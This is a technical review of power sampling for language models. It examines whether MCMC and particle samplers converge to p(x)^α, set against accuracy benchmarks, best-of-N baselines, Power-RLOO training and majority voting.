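Restarting from a new text is the easiest way to visit another mode, but pooling many short runs does not give the modes their correct weights. Suppose the target gives two modes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and half of the starting texts fall in each. The chain leaves the larger mode with probability 0.0001 per step and the smaller with probability 0.0009, which satisfies detailed balance. After 100 steps, the larger mode's share across runs is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.54. Even a million runs of this length would give an estimate near 0.54 instead of 0.9. Changing the mix of starting texts reveals the problem, because the pooled shares change with it.

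A restart preserves the target distribution if the sampler treats the new text as a Metropolis–Hastings proposal and can reject it, as it does when it cuts at the first token. Golowich and colleagues describe another correction for sequential Monte Carlo. It accepts the text from a finished run with probability proportional to Ẑ, the run's estimate of the normalising constant, and otherwise starts the run again. The accepted text is an exact sample from the target if the acceptance probability never has to be capped at 1.

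In the two-particle runs of the toy constraint problem, Ẑ is 1, 0.55 or 0.1, with probabilities 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36, and B's share of the weight is 1, 0.91 and 0 respectively. If the program accepts each run with probability Ẑ, it accepts 46 per cent of runs, and B's share of the accepted texts is (0.16 + 0.48 × 0.55 × 0.91)/0.46, or 0.87, compared with 0.60 without the correction. For real texts, the acceptance step requires an upper limit on Ẑ, and when a run finds a rarely visited mode, its Ẑ can exceed any limit based on earlier runs.

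## Whether better answers show that a sampler has converged

Papers on power sampling usually report how many problems a sampler solves, which is far easier to measure than its distance from the power distribution. The power distribution should favour correct solutions, but higher accuracy shows that a sampler is close to it only if this expectation holds and other distributions do not also raise accuracy.

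### The accuracy gains

Karan and Du compared their staged sampler with ordinary generation, generation at temperature 1/4, and copies of the models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved for two of their three models.

| Model and task | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
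|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming (HumanEval) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, science | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

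They credit the gains to the power distribution's preference for tokens with a few high-probability continuations, which makes it less likely to take wrong steps that look likely only because many low-probability continuations follow them. This is a good reason to want samples from the power distribution, but it doesn't show that the sampler produces them. Sampling at temperature 1/4 does not look ahead, yet it accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained in the table's first row.

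Azizi and colleagues draw a conclusion about convergence from a different measure, pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Their particle method, Power-SMC, had nearly the same pass@k curve as Karan and Du's sampler, and both reached about 98 per cent at k = 16. Azizi and colleagues take this as confirmation that both methods target the same distribution. But if each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability C, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − C)^k, so two samplers with no text in common would have the same curve if they solved each problem equally often. Variety across runs can even come from a failure to converge, because chains that get stuck near different starting texts return different solutions.

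### Chains that climb towards likely texts

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that power samplers succeed by searching for likely texts, without getting close to the power distribution. For Metropolis–Hastings, they split the acceptance ratio into the target ratio, p(y)^α/p(x)^α, and the proposal correction, q(x | y)/q(y | x). They compared 400 steps of the sampler with a rule that sets the correction to 1. As α rose, the target ratio increasingly determined which proposals the sampler accepted, and the log-probability traces had longer flat stretches. They conclude that the sampler turns into a greedy hill climber.

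How far this applies to Karan and Du's sampler depends on the proposal model, which Talwar and colleagues do not name for this comparison. If the unmodified base model generates the new endings, the correction offsets 1/α of the logarithm of the target ratio (half at α = 2, a quarter at α = 4). That would produce the trend they describe. Karan and Du instead draw proposals from the base model at temperature 1/α, so the correction cancels the powered probabilities and leaves only the ratio of rescaling constants.

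Without the correction, the chain's stationary distribution would in either case be proportional to s(x)q(x) instead of the target s(x), where q(x) is the proposal model's probability of the whole text. In the toy model with α = 2 and proposals at temperature 1/2, B's share would be 0.95 instead of 0.82.

A flat trace doesn't by itself show that a chain is trapped, because a sharp target produces one even when the chain mixes well. In the toy model with α = 4 and proposals from the base model, B's text has a target probability of 0.995. A chain started from an A text comes within total variation distance 0.01 of the target in nine steps. But once it reaches B's text, it leaves with probability only 0.002 per step, so it has a 44 per cent chance of staying there for 400 steps. Distinguishing a trapped chain from a concentrated target requires running chains from different starting texts.

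The sampler's response to α is also hard to interpret. Karan and Du found that accuracy stayed roughly level for α of 2 and above, which they regard as robustness. A search for the most likely text would show the same pattern, but exact sampling might too. If one solution's log-probability is 10 nats higher than another's, the power distribution favours it by a factor of e²⁰ at α = 2 and e⁴⁰ at α = 4, so exact sampling would almost never return the less likely solution at either value.

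Log-probability gives a sharper test than accuracy. Differentiating log Z twice with respect to α shows that, under the power distribution, the average of log p(x) rises with α at a rate equal to the variance of log p(x). If the log-probabilities of a sampler's texts have a standard deviation of 5 nats at α = 2, raising α to 2.1 should raise their average by about 2.5 nats. A sampler that fails this test has not converged, but one stuck in a single mode can still pass.

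Talwar and colleagues plotted the log-probabilities of texts sampled for one MATH500 problem at α = 1.5, 2 and 4. Power-SMC's texts stayed in the same narrow band at all three values. That alone would be consistent with a concentrated target, since a narrow band should barely move as α changes. But texts from a model they trained to imitate the target covered a wide range that shifted upwards as α grew. This suggests that Power-SMC had lost variety, at least on this problem.

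### Populations that shrink to a few texts

The particle measurements show that loss more directly. Talwar and colleagues ran Power-SMC with 64 particles and α = 4. Between resamplings, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. If the log weights are roughly normal with variance σ², the effective sample size is about N · e^(−σ²), so a drop to one eighth requires a standard deviation of only 1.4 nats. By the end of generation, the particles shared just six distinct prefixes.

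These figures show that the final population can't be treated as 64 draws. They are weaker evidence about the single text that Power-SMC returns, because each population could consist of near-copies while the returned text still varied correctly from run to run. The difference between variation within a run and variation across runs also explains why two sets of results on diversity seem to conflict. Azizi and colleagues measured pass@k with k independent runs and got high values. Talwar and colleagues used reweighted particles from a single run, because k separate populations would have taken too much compute, and got poor values.

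Changing the number of particles can reveal a failure to converge, because adding more would make no difference if there were already enough. In *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026) ran Power-SMC on MATH500 with 8 and with 64 particles, using three random seeds. They set aside the third of the problems with the least uncertainty, as indicated by the particle weights. On the rest, moving to 64 particles raised accuracy by 2.3 points more than a fresh run with 8 did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.4).

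To test whether the weights matter for accuracy, Talwar and colleagues replaced them with a simple selection rule. Their method, best-of-N with resampling, generates 16 texts at temperature 1/4. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four with the highest log-probability under the base model and copies them until there are 16 again. It is not designed to sample from the power distribution. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0 per cent of the problems and Power-SMC solved 70.6 per cent, compared with 63.1 per cent for temperature 1/4 alone. The gap of 0.6 points is three problems out of 500, so we cannot infer from a score of about 70 per cent which distribution a method samples from.

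On the science questions, the selection rule scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below Power-SMC for all three models. Power-SMC itself scored within 1.4 points of sampling at temperature 1/4, so there was little gain for the rule to reproduce.

They make a related argument about the method in *Scalable Power Sampling*, which estimates each token's future correction by averaging over sampled continuations. The terms in that average can differ by hundreds of nats, so the most likely continuation almost entirely determines the average. The argument is sound for long continuations, but they did not test it experimentally.

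### Training a model towards the target

If samplers cannot reach the power distribution, their accuracy says little about whether it is a good target. Talwar and colleagues therefore trained models to approximate it, using a method they call Power-RLOO. It starts from the fine-tuning objective behind reward-weighted targets and sets the reward to r(x) = β(α − 1) log p(x). The optimum is then proportional to

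p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) = p(x)^α.

The loss of a trained model q is the average of log q(x) − α log p(x) over texts x drawn from q. At each training step, the model writes 32 solutions to each of ten problems. The update makes a token more likely if, from that position onwards, its solution contributes less to the loss than the other solutions do on average. Training moves through α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, with 200 steps at each value. The model always generates at temperature 1/α, so it only has to learn the correction for future tokens.

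Unlike a Markov chain, a trained model gives every text a probability that anyone can compute. Talwar and colleagues say that the loss therefore measures directly how close the model is to the target. But log π(x) = α log p(x) − log Z, so

loss = KL(q‖π) − log Z.

Suppose the loss falls from 100 to 82. If log Z is −80, the KL divergence has dropped from 20 to 2, which is most of the way to the target. If log Z is −40, it has dropped from 60 to 42. The fall in loss therefore shows how much closer the model has moved to the target, but not how far away it still is. Since Z is at most 1 for a power distribution, the loss is also an upper bound on the divergence, but this bound is useful only when the loss is close to zero.

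Estimates of log Z from particle weights are too low on average, so adding one gives a lower bound on the divergence, which cannot show that the divergence is small.

The same estimates do allow us to compare a trained model with a particle sampler. The sampler's KL divergence from the target is at most log Z minus the average of log Ẑ, while the model's is log Z plus the loss. If the average of log Ẑ is greater than minus the loss, the sampler is closer to the target, whatever Z is. The opposite result would be inconclusive, because the sampler's expression is only an upper bound. Talwar and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their claim that Power-RLOO is far more faithful than Power-SMC rests mainly on the log-probability plot for one problem.

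The table shows their accuracy results in per cent, with α = 4. Best-of-N here picks the finished text with the highest average log-probability per token.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: science | Phi-3.5-mini: mathematics | Phi-3.5-mini: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1/4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Best-of-N | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Power-SMC | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
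| Power-RLOO | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

Power-RLOO scored highest on both tasks with the Qwen model, but it trailed Power-SMC by three points in mathematics with Phi. Talwar and colleagues conclude that a faithful approximation helps only when the base model already suits the task. Two models with one training run each are weak evidence for that conclusion. They also write that best-of-N outperformed Power-RLOO on the science questions, which their table contradicts.

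In the Qwen model, pass@k fell as α rose, although α = 1.5 improved it for large k. If the trained model approximates the power distribution reasonably well, that distribution is less varied at α = 4 than the high pass@k of independent sampler runs suggests.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports much larger gains from training. The model being trained generates candidates for a particle sampler, which weights them using the power distribution of a frozen teacher model. Training raised accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23.0 points over the untrained model at the same temperature. One generation from the trained model also scored 2.4 points higher than published power sampling with 64 candidates. Yet the models learned a sharpening exponent of only 1.19 to 2.02, depending on a setting in the loss, while most power samplers target 4. Large gains in accuracy evidently do not require a close match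 to the power distribution with α = 4.

### The pull towards short texts

Power-RLOO has no score for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B because training collapsed. The model learned to write very short texts that did not solve the problems. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the target, since each token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1 and the power α magnifies the effect.

Suppose a base model gives one short, useless reply with probability 0.001 and otherwise writes one of e⁶⁰ equally likely solutions. With α = 4, the short reply's score is 0.001⁴ = 10⁻¹², while the solutions' combined score is about e⁶⁰ × e⁻²⁴⁰ = e⁻¹⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁷⁸. An exact sampler would therefore almost always return the useless reply.

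Practical samplers avoid such replies because they rarely propose them. If the end token has probability 0.01 and another token has 0.9, sampling at temperature 1/4 picks the end token about once in 66 million times. A population of 64 particles will almost certainly not contain the short reply, so reweighting cannot favour it. At α = 1.5, where Power-RLOO begins, sampling picks the end token about once in 850 times. With 320 texts per training step, the short reply would appear often, which may be why training led to it.

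A sampler can therefore score better because it has not converged. Talwar and colleagues make this point about Power-SMC and best-of-N. It also fits a result from Karan and Du, whose sampler produced solutions averaging 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model, even though the target favours short texts when other things are equal. The collapse is less conclusive, because training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target.

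Scoring a few short replies directly is a check that takes little compute. Z is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least p(x)^α for any text x. If a single text's score, p(x)^α, is far above a sampler's estimate of Z, the sampler has missed nearly all of the target. For the hardest level of MATH500 problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and α = 4, the particle weights of Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues imply a log Z of about −98 on average, though they average the weights slightly differently from the standard estimator. Any reply with a log-probability above −24.5 would score higher than that. A ten-token reply would do so if its tokens had a typical probability of 0.09, so a bare final answer might well exceed the estimate.

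Instruction-tuned models are partly protected because they seldom stop early. For a base model, it is safer to put the requirement into the target, for example by allowing only texts that contain a worked solution. Otherwise, the output stays good only as long as the sampler fails to converge.

### Comparisons at equal cost

If power samplers only search for likely texts, simpler searches should do as well with the same amount of computation. Zhou and colleagues tested this for their sampler with entropy-based cuts. For each problem, they counted all the tokens the sampler generated, including those in rejected proposals. They drew independent texts until these totaled at least as many tokens, and picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

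| Model and task | Best-of-N, temperature 1 | Best-of-N, low temperature | Entropy-based cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 49.1 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2026 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, HumanEval | 68.4 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2026 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

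The sampler beat best-of-N at temperature 1 in all six settings and low-temperature best-of-N in five. Nine of these eleven wins were significant at the 5 per cent level, and five remained so after a strict correction for twelve comparisons. On AIME 2026, neither win over best-of-N at temperature 1 was significant.

Azizi and colleagues also found that Power-SMC beat best-of-N, although they matched the number of candidates instead of tokens. Power-SMC with 64 particles scored higher than the most likely of 64 base-model texts in all six settings. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC scored 71.5 per cent and best-of-N scored 67.0 per cent.

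These results are good evidence that the samplers are useful, and they count against the view that picking the likeliest of several finished texts explains all of the gain. But the choice of baseline matters. In three of Zhou and colleagues' six settings, low-temperature best-of-N did worse than a single low-temperature text, so its selection rule made the results worse. Talwar and colleagues found that ranking by average instead of total log-probability raised best-of-N from 62.6 to 67.2 per cent on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, and resampling during generation raised it to 70.0. Neither comparison included best-of-N with resampling, which came closest to Power-SMC.

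Comparisons with best-of-N don't test convergence, because best-of-N is not designed to sample from the power distribution. A sampler that beats it finds more correct solutions for the same number of tokens, which a chain far from its limiting distribution can also do.

Comparing samplers that share a target is more informative, as with the two swap schedules for parallel tempering, because converged samplers would score the same. Zhou and colleagues ran uniform and entropy-based cuts with the same staged targets, proposal model and number of steps. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampler with uniform cuts solved 72.1 per cent of problems and the one with entropy-based cuts solved 78.3 per cent, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 10¹¹ times. This is the best support for entropy-based cuts, but it is also strong evidence that at least one of the samplers was still well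 short of convergence. With Qwen3-8B-Base the scores were 79.5 and 80.2 per cent. Both samplers may have converged there, or they may have missed the target by similar amounts.

### More correct texts, worse votes

Even a perfect sample from the power distribution can lead to worse answers if the user combines several texts, commonly by generating many solutions and taking the most frequent final answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) shows how sharpening can make such a vote pick the wrong answer.

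Suppose three different solutions lead to the correct answer, each with probability 0.2, and a single wrong solution has probability 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is spread over many unlikely texts. Under the base model, the correct answer wins the vote by 0.6 to 0.3. With α = 4, the three correct solutions together score 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048 and the wrong one scores 0.3⁴ = 0.0081, so the wrong answer wins with about 63 per cent of the probability. Eight attempts would still include a correct one about 98 per cent of the time, so pass@8 would not reveal that the wrong answer now wins the vote.

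They call this a coverage mismatch. They also describe a dose mismatch, in which the same α changes the output distribution far more for some problems than for others. For α just above 1, the KL divergence from the power distribution to the base model is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of log p(x). The divergence is therefore 100 times as large for a problem where log p(x) has a standard deviation of 20 nats as for one where it is 2. So a number of steps or particles that is ample for convergence on one prompt may be far too small for another.

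Yang and colleagues had three models each write eight texts per problem, then compared an equal vote with one that weighted each text by p(x)³, the importance weight for α = 4. The weighted vote was worse in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. It was better in the other two, both in programming. The largest drop was on olympiad mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, where the score fell from 34.1 to 15.7 per cent, below the 21.5 per cent for a single text.

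In a representative setting, weighting raised the correct answer's average share from 0.433 to 0.464, but its lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072. If these figures are averages over problems, the strongest wrong answer had an average share of 0.464 + 0.072 = 0.536 after weighting. The two shares add up to 1, so all other answers had lost practically all their weight. This would happen if one of the eight texts carried nearly all the weight on each problem.

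The experiment thus seems to test picking the likeliest of eight texts, which approximates the power distribution poorly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted votes are not fresh samples from the target. They found that a weighted vote gave the same answer as repeated Power-SMC runs on 99.55 per cent of 1,118 questions, but that vote used the particles of a Power-SMC run instead of base-model texts. The example with four solutions shows that the problem can occur with exact samples, but how often it does is still unknown.

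### When the distribution has to be right

Someone who needs only one good solution can judge a sampler by its accuracy for a given number of tokens, whether or not it has converged. The fair comparison is with strong search methods, including best-of-N with resampling. If the sampler is more accurate than these for the same number of tokens, it is worth using, although "likelihood-guided search" may describe it better than "sampling".

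Other uses depend on the frequencies themselves. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a program crashes on inputs drawn from a language model constrained by a grammar. If 2 per cent of inputs from the target distribution cause a crash and all of them lie in a mode that the sampler misses, the estimated crash rate will be zero however many inputs it draws. A developer who only wants to find a crash doesn't need correct frequencies, and might prefer a biased sampler that produces more unusual inputs. Errors in the exact shares don't change the result of a vote over answers as long as the same answer still leads.

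How accurate an estimate of uncertainty must be depends on its use. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues turn the estimate of Z into an entropy, log Ẑ/(1 − α), which is high when a model spreads its probability over many solutions. They use it to decide which problems deserve more particles, which only requires ranking the problems. The rankings from 8 and 64 particles had a correlation of at least 0.95. Reporting the entropy as a fact about the model requires a much more accurate estimate. They prove that with α = 4 the standard estimate falls more than one nat below the true value in at most 5 per cent of runs, even with 8 particles. No similar limit applies to how far it can rise above the true value, so a sampler that misses a short, likely reply can make the model appear far more uncertain than it is.
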